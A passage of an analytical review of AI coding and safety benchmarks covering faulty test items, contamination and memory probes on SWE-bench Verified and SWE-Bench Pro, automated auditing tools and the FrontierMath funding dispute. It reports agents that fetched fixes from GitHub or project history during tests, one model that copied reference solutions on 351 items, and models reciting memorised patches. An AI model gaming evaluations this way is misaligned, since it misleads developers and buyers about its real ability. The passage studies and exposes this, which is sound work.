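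Some of the unsolved items are simply hard. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, examined the 51 items that none of the ten best leaderboard entries had solved. Before any of those agents existed, human reviewers had estimated how long each fix would take. They expected a third of these 51 to take over an hour and 14% to take less than 15 minutes. Of the 285 items that all ten entries solved, they expected 49% to take less than 15 minutes, a difference that broken tests alone wouldn't produce.

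### Ways to detect contamination

OpenAI also charged that models had seen the answers. One way to check is to search the training data for the test items. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a study that did this for StarCoder, an open code model. An automatic search, followed by expert checks, found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the training data. Matches need checking because common bits of code appear in many places. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) treats matches only as leads that a person must confirm at the source.

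Researchers without access to the training data can check for copying by comparing a model's answers with the reference. *SWE Atlas* (2026) did this for a newer coding benchmark. The tests that models wrote typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference version, whereas copying would push the figure towards 100%. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes giving a model the same problem in several separate sessions, on the theory that a model reciting an answer will write the same thing every time. Both methods work poorly on short fixes, since there may be only one sensible way to write two lines of code.

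Another test is whether a model can complete the canary strings in a benchmark's files. If it can, it has probably trained on those files. OpenAI urges model developers to strictly filter out files containing these strings, and benchmark makers to protect their datasets with passwords. Neither measure does much to protect SWE-bench Verified, because the original fixes are part of the projects' own public code, which has no canary strings. A developer could remove every copy of the benchmark and still train on most of the answers.

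Researchers can do without markers by collecting similar problems that the model is unlikely to have seen and checking whether it does worse on them. *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes an automated pipeline for collecting such problems from GitHub. Prathifkumar and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified with some of these problems and with problems from five other popular Python projects. They showed two Claude models only the text of each issue and asked which files the fix would change. Claude 3.5 named every file correctly for 65% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, about 12% of those from the five other projects and 12–17% of those from SWE-rebench.

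*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reports a similar test. Given the issue text and the project's name, o3 could name a file that needed fixing in 76% of SWE-bench Verified items. No model exceeded 53% on projects outside SWE-bench, even though these included NumPy and pandas, which are as famous as the projects in SWE-bench.

But parallel items never match perfectly. If fixes in one set change more files than fixes in another, naming all the files is harder regardless of what the model remembers. When Prathifkumar and colleagues also supplied a list of the project's files and asked for just one correct answer, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on SWE-rebench items from January 2025 (87.2%) than on SWE-bench Verified (83.6%). So part of the large gap may come from how they scored the answers.

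### What OpenAI's memory probes found

A memory probe tests whether a model can give details that it could know only if it had seen the item. OpenAI automated this by giving GPT-5 the description, reference patch and tests for every item in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 then questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much item-specific information the three revealed, and a further check made sure that GPT-5's questions hadn't given the answer away.

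OpenAI concluded that all three had seen at least some of the items or their solutions in training. It published one example for each, and they differ a lot in strength:

- **GPT-5.2** reproduced a fix to the login code of Django, a framework for building websites. The hint already said that the code shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. The fix is two lines that stop early if the username or password is missing, and a good Django programmer could have written them without any memory of the original.
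- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. It had clearly memorised them. But they are lines that the original patch deleted, so any model taking the test can read them in the old code.
- **Gemini 3 Flash** got nothing except an item's ID. It described the bug, gave the exact correction and even had the right line numbers, which is very hard to explain unless it had seen the fix.

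OpenAI didn't publish the share of items that each model could recall, but *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did. Human experts revealed each issue to the model piece by piece and watched for details they hadn't yet supplied. Every model tested showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the items and recalled the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

Even that doesn't show how much the scores are inflated. A model may remember a fix it could easily have written anyway, or benefit from something it once read but can't recite. OpenAI's best evidence that memory raised scores is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that wasn't in the description. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added `edit_only` around version 4.1 and decided to include it.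 If memory explains all 31 passes, it added 6.2 points to the score through those items, though some of the passes may have been good guesses.

To measure score inflation directly, Chen and colleagues reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it, while keeping the bug and the program's behaviour the same. Three models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by between 6.0 and 11.2 points. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but it was tested only on the 300 items with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline.

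The disguise might just have made the items harder. To check, Chen and colleagues tried it with one model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 110 items newer than the model. It solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model had lost about a quarter of its passes with the disguise, but a loss of that size here would be only four or five items, which chance could hide. The experiment also can't separate memory of a particular fix from general familiarity with Django, which would help anyone working on it.

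Liu and colleagues looked for contamination in another way and found none. They reasoned that models that had memorised answers should do better on older fixes, but the top ten entries' success hardly varied with a fix's age. This is weak evidence against contamination, because even the newest fixes in SWE-bench Verified had been public for a long time when developers trained these models, so old and new fixes may have leaked about equally.

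### SWE-Bench Pro and the July 2026 audit

Scale AI made SWE-Bench Pro as a harder successor. It has 1,865 items, according to Tessl, a software company, and 731 of them are public. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that the test covers Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python. Each item supplements the issue with a human-written list of requirements, which should tell the model in advance about names like `get_annotation`.

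Before recommending SWE-Bench Pro in February, OpenAI probed whether models had memorized its tasks. It found fewer and milder cases of memorization than with SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. At the time, OpenAI reported no audit of the tasks themselves.

An independent auditor published a review of 100 randomly chosen items the next day, with Claude doing much of the analysis. The most common fault was tests that barely checked the feature. In an item from the forum software NodeBB, for example, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address, so neither checked this. A correct solution would fail another item, from a tool called Flipt. The project's programmers had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their tests from before they noticed the mistake.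 The auditor concluded that SWE-Bench Pro was much worse than the benchmark it was replacing. Someone else checked the whole public set and estimated that 15–24% of the items were unsolvable. They reported this to the makers and got no reply.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* followed on July 8. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public items, and flagged 286. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored each project's code several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 items broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers examined each item and formed an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

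The faults were overly strict tests, instructions that omitted requirements, tests that covered too little, and misleading instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites an item from the Open Library project whose description specifies one space where the hidden test requires two. The engineers and the AI agents differed most over tests that covered too little, which the engineers identified as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

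Both reviews covered only flagged items, so the true figure would be higher if the filter missed any faults. But engineers who see only suspicious items may come to expect faults, and including unflagged items would have shown how often they wrongly judged a sound item faulty. OpenAI still had enough evidence to write that "we retract our earlier recommendation to adopt SWE-Bench Pro", though it named no replacement.

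### What a score of 80.3% must contain

In eight months, the best score on the public items had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the items are broken, only 70% are sound. A model that solved every sound item would score 70%, so at least 10.3 of the 80.3 points must come from broken ones. The exact minimum depends on whose count is right:

| | Agents' count | OpenAI's estimate | Engineers' count |
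|---|---|---|---|
| Broken items | 200 | about 219 | 249 |
| Sound items | 531 | about 512 | 482 |
| Items solved at 80.3% | 587 | 587 | 587 |
| Minimum solved among the broken | 56 | about 75 | 105 |
| In percentage points | 7.7 | 10.3 | 14.4 |

These are minimums because they assume that the model solved every sound item. If it missed some, it solved more of the broken ones.

A pass on a broken item can be deserved, since tests that cover too little accept complete fixes as well as incomplete ones. But even if the model legitimately solved every item with such tests, by the engineers' count at least 36 of its passes were on items with other faults, most of which should have made a competent programmer fail.

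Luck or memory could explain some of those, but a model could also look up the answer during the test. CAIS found agents searching the project's stored history for the later fix, or downloading the corrected code from GitHub. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied the reference solution on 351 of the items it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those items, a loss of 114 passes, or 15.6 points. A copied reference patch will also pass a test that requires an unstated function name, because the patch contains that name.

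*Vibe Coding* (2026) lists a score of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 items, the model passed 475. OpenAI's engineers considered 82 items flawed, which leaves 418, so the model must have passed at least 57 that they had described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or person. It may have memorized the answers or become very good at predicting what the original programmers did. The engineers may also have judged the items too harshly.

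### Scale AI's repaired version

Scale AI responded in October. Dan and colleagues, most of whom work there, cite OpenAI's audit and go further. They repaired 391 of the 731 public items and discarded 89, changing or removing 66% of the set.

That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 228 of the repaired items, the main problem was the grading program or the computer environment, for example a run that started far more tests than it needed and ran out of memory. Another 190 items had unstated requirements, contradictory instructions or inadequate tests, which are roughly the faults OpenAI counted. They make up 26% of the set, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agents. The maker of the benchmark, with every reason to find fewer faults, found about as many. (Scale AI's own AI-assisted audits also flagged exactly 200 items, but that is a coincidence, and they needn't be the same 200.)

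Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged items, or about two hours per item. When the instructions left out something the tests checked, the engineers added it to the instructions and never changed the test to fit. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original item nor the answer, then had to solve the new version from the text alone. In one item, the model had to list the applications on a Mac. The tests required the name "Sample", but the instructions implied "Sample.app". No model had solved the item before the repair. Once the instructions mentioned the ending, all five systems that retried it solved it.

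Dan and colleagues also blocked internet access during the test and graded each patch on a clean copy of the project. Under these conditions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 items, missing four, and another Anthropic model missed six. The repaired benchmark can still separate cheaper models, which scored as low as 87.2%, but it is saturated for the strongest models. Faulty items probably accounted for much of the room for improvement that the old version seemed to leave. The models may still have solved some items from memory. Dan and colleagues concede that the original fixes are older than the models, and that blocking the internet doesn't stop a model from remembering them.

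### OpenAI as auditor and competitor

OpenAI had something to gain from both audits. Martinez and Franch found in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude models dominated the SWE-bench leaderboards. According to *Vibe Coding*, Anthropic still publishes SWE-bench Verified scores with its releases, while other developers have mostly stopped.

The commercial interest is even clearer with SWE-Bench Pro. In June, three weeks before OpenAI's audit, the ranking firm Artificial Analysis dropped it from its index of coding agents because some models had copied answers. The Decoder reports that when the firm switched to another test, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points with GPT-5.5 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests.

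Still, there is little reason to doubt that the items are bad. The findings embarrassed OpenAI. Its February audit criticised a benchmark it had made and listed its own model among the contaminated ones, and its July audit showed that it had given the whole industry bad advice. More importantly, the independent auditor had already found the same kinds of fault, and Scale AI found them afterwards, against its own interest.

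Bias is more likely in OpenAI's choice of what to audit. A company can audit only the benchmarks on which it trails, and every fault it reports can still be real. The choice of items within a benchmark can introduce bias too. The February sample consisted of items that OpenAI's o3 failed. If OpenAI had deleted the 82 flawed items and recalculated everyone's score, it would have removed many of o3's failures while keeping rivals' failures on items that o3 solved. OpenAI didn't publish such a ranking, but anyone correcting one after an audit should choose items without regard to which company's model failed them. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write privately, such as its own GDPval, which are harder for outsiders to check.

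### No leaderboard without an audit trail

OpenAI published its conclusions and a few examples, but not its verdict on each item. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, considers this a serious gap, and proposes a rule for the whole field: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score should come with an account of

- how people reviewed the items, and which they removed
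- which unstated details the tests require
- what the maker did to prevent and detect leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- the score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one.

For SWE-Bench Pro, a buyer would see 80.3% on all 731 items next to a second score on the 482 that the engineers didn't judge to be broken. If the second score was much lower, the buyer would know that broken items had raised the model's score considerably. Anyone with OpenAI's verdicts and the results for each item could calculate the second score in minutes, and could also check whether the verdicts favoured OpenAI's models.

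Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a private coding test but did not say what was in the test or how anyone had checked it. Developers do disclose some doubts about public tests. In the same announcement, OpenAI published a SWE-Bench Pro score and noted in a footnote that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation on that test. Anthropic also published its scores with a similar footnote when it released Claude Opus 4.7.

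Publishing a list of the unstated details that tests require, as the proposal suggests, could do harm because it would reveal answers that the next generation of models may train on. This hardly matters for SWE-bench Verified, because its tests are already public. The maker of a held-out set would do better to publish the number and type of faults and show the details only to an outside checker.

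Ganhotra doesn't say who would enforce the rule. Leaderboard operators are the obvious candidates, since they could refuse any entry without the required information, but the SWE-bench leaderboard would first need clearer information about which model each entry used. Liu and colleagues found that only 61 of its 134 entries for SWE-bench Verified identified a single model in a usable form.

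## Auditing benchmarks by machine, and how audits go wrong

In May 2026, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues reported in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that an AI agent had audited 34,000 benchmark items for roughly 60 cents each. Scale AI's engineers needed about two hours for each flagged item in SWE-Bench Pro. At that pace, one engineer would take more than 30 years to get through all 34,000 items. The tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, runs on Anthropic's Claude and flagged a quarter of the items as seriously faulty, but that figure is reliable only if the tool is rarely wrong.

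### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

One item the tool flagged comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The agent has to run Windows 3.11 in an emulator (a program that imitates another computer) and let other programs send it keystrokes. The audit takes five steps:

1. **Gather the files.** One agent downloads the benchmark's code, data and paper. It then writes a script that lists every task in the same format, with its instruction, reference solution, tests and supporting files.
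2. **Inspect the task.** A second agent checks whether the instruction is clear, whether the computer environment allows what the instruction asks, and whether the grading is fair. In the Windows task, the test sends keystrokes through a file called `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`. The instruction never mentions that file, and the emulator has many other valid ways to receive keystrokes.
3. **Rate the severity.** The agent imagines giving only the instruction to five experienced developers and asks whether most would produce a solution that passes. A gap they could close with some digging is minor (1), and one that no expertise could close is major (2). A task that is hard but clear gets 0. The Windows task got a 2.
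4. **Cite evidence.** The agent names the files that support its claim, here the instruction, the test and the reference solution.
5. **Propose a fix.** The benchmark maker could state the file's location in the instruction, or let the test accept any working connection.

In static mode, the auditor reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents' attempts and the test results, which can reveal faults that appear only when the task runs.

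The method also works on plain questions. One question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images, is about what kind of building a painting was made for. The answer key lists a royal palace, but the painting is Fra Angelico's *Annunciation*, a fresco in a Florentine convent, so a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

### A quarter of 34,285 tasks

Wang and colleagues ran the static audit on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks appeared in at least two of five recent model announcements, and the rest came from papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The auditor reported at least one major issue in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

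The rate of major issues was highest in safety and alignment (42.2%), medicine (41.5%) and professional work (38.4%), and lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%). A mathematics problem usually has a single numerical answer that a program can easily check. Safety tests often need an AI judge or a detailed marking scheme, and about half of the issues in that field concerned grading.

These percentages depend on which tasks went into the pool. The team audited at most a few hundred tasks from most large benchmarks, so a benchmark with 26,529 questions contributed 500. In three of the 22 safety benchmarks, the auditor flagged almost every task, 338 out of 343. Without those three, the safety rate would be 36.8%. When an auditor flags a whole benchmark, the shared grading code may have a single fault, or the auditor may have repeated one misunderstanding on every task.

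### Removing tasks and repairing them

Wang and colleagues then recalculated public leaderboards without the tasks that the trajectory audit had flagged. Average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. On SWE-bench Verified, the top three entries kept their places, but one entry further down rose eight places and another fell eight. These shifts reflect small differences in score, since only half a point, or two or three tasks, separated seventh place from fifteenth after the change. On Terminal-Bench 2, the leader stayed first while one entry climbed from eleventh to fourth.

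Higher scores after the flagged tasks were removed don't prove that those tasks were broken, because removing any group of hard tasks would raise scores. The team replies that the auditor also flagged tasks that agents had passed, so it wasn't just flagging the ones they failed. That helps, but repairing the tasks and running the agents again would be a better test.

In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used users' complaints, an AI auditor and human review to repair 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, then tested 19 agents on the old and new versions. Scores moved by up to 12 points, but no agent moved more than three places in the ranking. Five tasks accounted for 62.7% of the change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents had often solved those five, but the old tests had rejected their solutions. Other repairs made tasks stricter, and the two weakest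 agents scored lower on the new version. Since the hard tasks stayed in, the results are good evidence that faults had distorted the scores. They also suggest that deleting flagged tasks exaggerates the effect on rankings.

### Recall and precision

Measuring how good an auditor is requires a benchmark with known faults. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had proposed changes to 22 tasks, and Wang and colleagues extracted from these 21 faults that could trip up an agent. They compared the faults with 24 findings from their trajectory audit, which used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, for this test.

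**Recall** is the share of known faults that the auditor finds. It found 14 of the 21, a recall of 66.7%. **Precision** is the share of the auditor's findings that are correct. Of its 24 findings, 14 matched a known fault, a precision of 58.3%. Both figures use strict matching, which requires the same underlying cause. Also counting findings where the auditor noticed the right problem but explained it differently raises recall to 81.0% and precision to 70.8%.

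One of the faults it missed was in a task about speeding up a database query. The test also required the database file to remain unchanged, but the instruction didn't include this requirement.

The precision figure is probably too low, because a correct finding counts as false if the maintainers hadn't noticed the fault. Wang's team reviewed 11 findings on seven tasks outside the maintainers' list and judged eight of the findings correct.

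The measured recall may be too high. Buchanan and colleagues worked on the maintainers' fixes with an AI auditor, using models that included Claude Opus 4.6, so faults that this model easily notices were more likely to be on the list. The paper correctly describes the fixes as entirely independent of its own findings, but it doesn't discuss this possible bias. The sample of 21 faults is also small, so the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 45% to 83%.

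Buchanan and colleagues' auditor had 57.1% precision and 71.4% recall against the final set of repairs, but they call this agreement with the release, since the auditor had helped to choose the repairs. They got cleaner evidence from Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from other benchmarks. Its makers reviewed all 34 tasks in a random sample and confirmed 12 of the auditor's 14 flags. Because they also reviewed the tasks it had passed, they found faults it had missed, such as a wrong reference answer.

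Checking an audit with a second AI is easier but gives weaker evidence that the audit is right. Two coding assistants, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, agreed closely on what was wrong with each Terminal-Bench task (0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), but they could still have made the same mistakes.

### What the 25.7% means

If an auditor flags a share $f$ of all tasks with precision $p$ and recall $r$, the true share of faulty tasks is

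$$d = f \times \frac{p}{r}.$$

Multiplying by $p$ removes the false alarms, and dividing by $r$ adds back the faults the auditor missed. With the Terminal-Bench figures, $25.7\% \times 0.583 / 0.667$ gives about 22.5%. This is close to the original 25.7% only because the auditor's false alarms (10) and misses (7) nearly cancelled out.

That calculation shouldn't be taken as an estimate for all 168 benchmarks. The 25.7% comes from static mode and a newer model, while the precision and recall come from trajectory mode on one benchmark. The precision and recall are also calculated over individual findings, whereas the 25.7% is a share of tasks.

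Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major static-mode findings from 12 well-known benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If those rates held across all the benchmarks, the auditor would have correctly identified a major fault in roughly 19–23% of tasks. The true figure could be higher, because a task with three reported faults is still faulty if only one is real. It could also be lower, because the other 156 benchmarks may be harder to audit.

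Nobody has measured how many faults static mode misses across the whole collection, but the two coding benchmarks that OpenAI audited suggest it misses a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, the static audit reported major issues in 21 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI's engineers found material flaws in 82 after checking only 138. On SWE-Bench Pro, the static audit reported major issues in 85 of 731 tasks, compared with OpenAI's 200 to 249. Some of the gap on SWE-Bench Pro may reflect disagreement about severity, because including tasks with only minor issues raises the static audit's total to 227. Scale AI's own review of SWE-Bench Pro also shows the limits of reading files. Dan and colleagues identified 161 tasks by having an AI compare instructions with tests and reference patches and a human review its flags. They found another 39 by studying agents' failed attempts.

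One tool flagged 25.7% of the tasks, but the share with real faults could be higher or lower. The figure is a good reason to inspect those 8,819 tasks, but not to reject a safety benchmark without reading the findings.

### The standard of proof

A claim that a test accepts wrong answers is easy to check in principle, by submitting a wrong answer and seeing whether it passes. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents.

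Their AI auditor read the grading programs and reported 723 suspected faults. A second AI agent tried to refute each one and rejected any that it could doubt, which left 158. The team then turned 70 findings into solutions and ran them through the real grading programs. This confirmed 36 faults and refuted two, and one run failed. The other 31 were inconclusive because even the reference solution didn't get full marks in the team's setup.

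The share of tasks reported as faulty depends on the evidence required. The team demonstrated a fault by running something in 27 of the 82 tasks (33%). The count rises to 62 (76%) if it includes faults that survived an attempt to refute them but that nobody had confirmed by running anything.

Of the findings the second agent rejected, 83% were rejected because the behaviour was intended or the severity was overstated, and only 4% because the first agent had misread code or invented numbers. The team also tested the auditor on one correct grading program and one with a planted fault, and it judged both correctly. This is a sensible control, but two programs are far too few to measure an error rate.

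### Five ways an audit can fail

Human researchers also make mistakes when they build audits, and the flawed results can look normal. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) document the bugs in their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two small open models.

Their audit edits test questions and watches the scores. Changing the format or wording shouldn't make much difference, while changing the meaning usually should. They summarise this as a ratio:

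$$\frac{\text{average change in score when the meaning changes}}{\text{larger of the average changes from reformatting and rewording}}$$

A ratio well above 1 suggests that the score responds mainly to meaning, though it doesn't show that the answers changed in the right direction. Five kinds of failure can spoil the result:

1. **The edits never reach the model.** The team's code changed the labels on answer options, but the scoring program built its questions from a separate template and ignored the changes.
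2. **The program misreads the answers.** On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it could extract an answer from only 44% of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong.
3. **The scoring doesn't follow the benchmark's rules.** The code may, for example, reverse which answer counts as good.
4. **The error margins are wrong.** An original question and its edited version belong together, and an analysis that treats them as unrelated gives unreliable intervals.
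5. **The metric doesn't suit the benchmark.** BBQ tests whether a model changes its answer when a person's demographic group changes. A fair model shouldn't, so a ratio of zero could mean that the benchmark is broken or that the model is fair.

The third failure produced the most misleading score. CrowS-Pairs consists of paired sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The code marked the more stereotyped sentence as the correct answer, so the Mistral model's score of 99% meant that it had chosen the stereotype almost every time. Anyone who saw only the score would have read it as near-perfect fairness.

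Repairs can also introduce new bugs. For ToxiGen, a test of hate-speech detection, the team rewrote the scoring to compare the probabilities of "toxic" and "non-toxic" as the next word. The program received only the 50 most likely words, which usually included neither, so it kept returning the same default answer and rewording appeared to have exactly zero effect. The team caught this only by looking at the raw probabilities. The repaired code gave a different verdict from the original for seven of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, and the team acknowledges leaving three problems unfixed.

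Li and colleagues therefore propose six checks that a result must pass before it counts as confirmatory evidence. None of their ten model-benchmark pairs did:

| Pairs | Why the evidence wasn't confirmatory |
|---|---|
| 3 | The edits didn't reach the text being scored, or the ratio didn't suit the benchmark |
| 3 | Nobody had validated the scoring against a reference or human judgments |
| 2 | The numbers failed a basic check; for example, one model scored 34.0% on BBQ, where guessing gives 33.3% |
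| 2 | They passed every check in operation, but two of the six checks were still only proposals |

The last row means that no pair could have passed, whatever its results. The missing checks were a statement of each benchmark's type and a full procedure for testing repairs. The count of zero passes is therefore not evidence for or against the validity of the five benchmarks. However, completing those two checks would not solve the problems in the other eight pairs.

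This account shows that such bugs can remain in the code until the results look ready to publish. It comes from one team describing its own code, so it can't show how common they are.

### Which contamination claims the evidence supports

Contamination audits have the same weakness, because a program that detects copied answers can be wrong. In October 2026, *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* examined nine setups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The paper distinguishes three ways answers can leak. A model may have trained on them, an agent may look them up during the test, or the test software may expose them by mistake.

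The researchers called a route closed only if they had complete evidence that it was blocked, and they counted missing records as unknown. They assessed three routes in each of nine setups, and none of the 27 could be called closed. They confirmed leaks in four setups, all caused by the test software, including one in an older version. Leaks were possible in many other places, but the researchers couldn't say how much any score had risen. Deciding whether a leak had happened also took judgment. The two reviewers agreed on only four of the nine setups before discussing their answers.

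The team then returned to the experiment by Liang and colleagues, in which models were much better at naming the file that needed fixing on SWE-bench Verified than on other projects. Those projects might have been harder, so the team matched each SWE-bench item with another bug fix from the same project, of similar date, length and complexity. It dropped any pair in which either bug report named the file.

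GPT-4.1 found a correct file for 71% of the SWE-bench items and 61% of the matched bug fixes, a gap of 10 points (95% interval −3 to +23). For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap was 7 points (−7 to +21). Both intervals include zero, so chance could explain the gaps, but so could a large benefit from memory. The matched bug fixes were also public, so the models may have trained on both groups, which would hide some of the effect of memory.

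The team dropped pairs with hints, which cut the sample from 199 to 100 and made the result less conclusive. If all 199 pairs had shown the same 10-point gap, the interval would have been about +1 to +19, just excluding zero, but some of the questions would have contained their answers.

A second experiment gave the models the file and asked them to write the fix. A program looked for exact lines from the original patch as a sign of memorisation and flagged three of 168 answers. When the researchers reviewed a sample by hand, they found that two of the three flags were false and that the program had caught only one of five answers that reproduced the original fix. Its recall and precision were both poor, though the sample was too small to measure either well. The researchers had decided in advance not to draw conclusions from a detector that failed this check, so they left open how common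 copying is and whether it is more common on SWE-bench.

Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) are less cautious in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*. In their control condition, one copy of a model relays a multiple-choice question as fully as it can to a second copy, which answers it. In the noisy condition, one or more copies delete parts of the question, rewrite it and add irrelevant text. Several models did better with the noisy versions, which the team interprets as a sign that fragments of the questions had triggered recall of training data.

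The gains could have more ordinary explanations than contamination. Several rewrites may together make a question clearer, and a model may do some of the reasoning while rewriting. Song and colleagues acknowledge that information from different rewrites could add up, but argue that this effect should be small. With only 100 questions, a gain of a few points could also be due to chance. Their method can identify scores worth investigating, but to support a finding of contamination, it would need a comparison on questions that the models had certainly never seen.

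### What an audit report must disclose

Before a buyer or regulator relies on an audit, its report should include:

- **The version and date of the benchmark.** Twelve of the 28 repaired Terminal-Bench tasks had faults that appeared after release, when outside software or web pages changed. A clean audit can go out of date.
- **How the auditor chose the items.** *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. It states that it therefore can't estimate how many passes were undeserved.
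- **The AI model, its instructions and the files it could see.** Static and trajectory audits of the same benchmark can give quite different results.
- **What counts as a confirmed fault.** BenchGuard, the auditing tool described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), labels a finding "Confirmed" if the AI itself considers it at least 80% likely to be real. Most readers would assume that someone had checked.
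- **Precision and recall, with error margins.** Measuring recall requires known or planted faults, or a human review of items that the auditor passed.
- **Every finding with its evidence, including disputed ones.** Wang and colleagues publish a case in which a human reviewer disagreed with their auditor. They also warn that a developer could pick which flagged tasks to exclude in order to raise its score.
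- **Bugs in the audit itself.** Li and colleagues want a log of each bug, how the team found it, what the wrong result looked like, whether a repair had caused it and how far fixing it moved the number.
- **The auditor's interests.** Auto Benchmark Audit uses Claude to judge benchmarks on which Claude competes. Nothing in the paper suggests bias, but a second run with another company's model would be a cheap check.

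Using a commercial model to audit a held-out test set exposes the questions, reference answers and grading code to the model's developer, whereas testing the model exposes only the questions. The benchmark maker could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but would have to measure that model's precision and recall from scratch.

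## FrontierMath: who paid for the test and who saw the answers

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original, very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and each has an answer that a program can check, often a whole number. Epoch AI kept the problems unpublished to prevent contamination. But OpenAI had paid for them and had most of the answers, and the public learned this only after an OpenAI model set a record on the test.

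### From commission to disclosure

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that the organization then approached several potential funders and reached a deal with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. The contract required OpenAI's permission before Epoch AI could name it publicly. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November launch but didn't get it in time, so the paper introducing FrontierMath didn't name OpenAI.

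On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch AI added a sentence to the fifth version of its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The sentence didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the solutions.

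This became public in January 2025, after a contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that Epoch AI had not told the contributing mathematicians about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI then published the terms of ownership.

More than 60 mathematicians had written problems under confidentiality agreements that covered only the problems. According to the LessWrong post, most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI allowed it to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor, but Epoch AI concedes that many didn't know. The contract therefore explains why the public didn't learn the sponsor's name in November, but not why Epoch AI didn't tell these contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

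### Funding, ownership, access and training

Much of the argument in January ran four issues together, although the evidence for them differs:

| Issue | What is known | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, and later paid for a harder set. | Established, but not the sum |
| Ownership | OpenAI owns the 300 problems. Epoch AI can test any model on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share them with anyone else. | Established |
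| Access to answers | OpenAI had the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned held-out set of 50. | Established |
| Use in training | OpenAI had promised orally not to train on the material. | A breach was only suspected |

Besiroglu said the held-out set already existed and that OpenAI hadn't seen it. At about the same time, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that his team was still developing it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model*. Epoch AI's official statement supports Glazer's account. It describes the team as "finalizing" the set and adds that OpenAI would receive the 50 questions but not their solutions. So when OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch AI had no finished held-out set to check it against.

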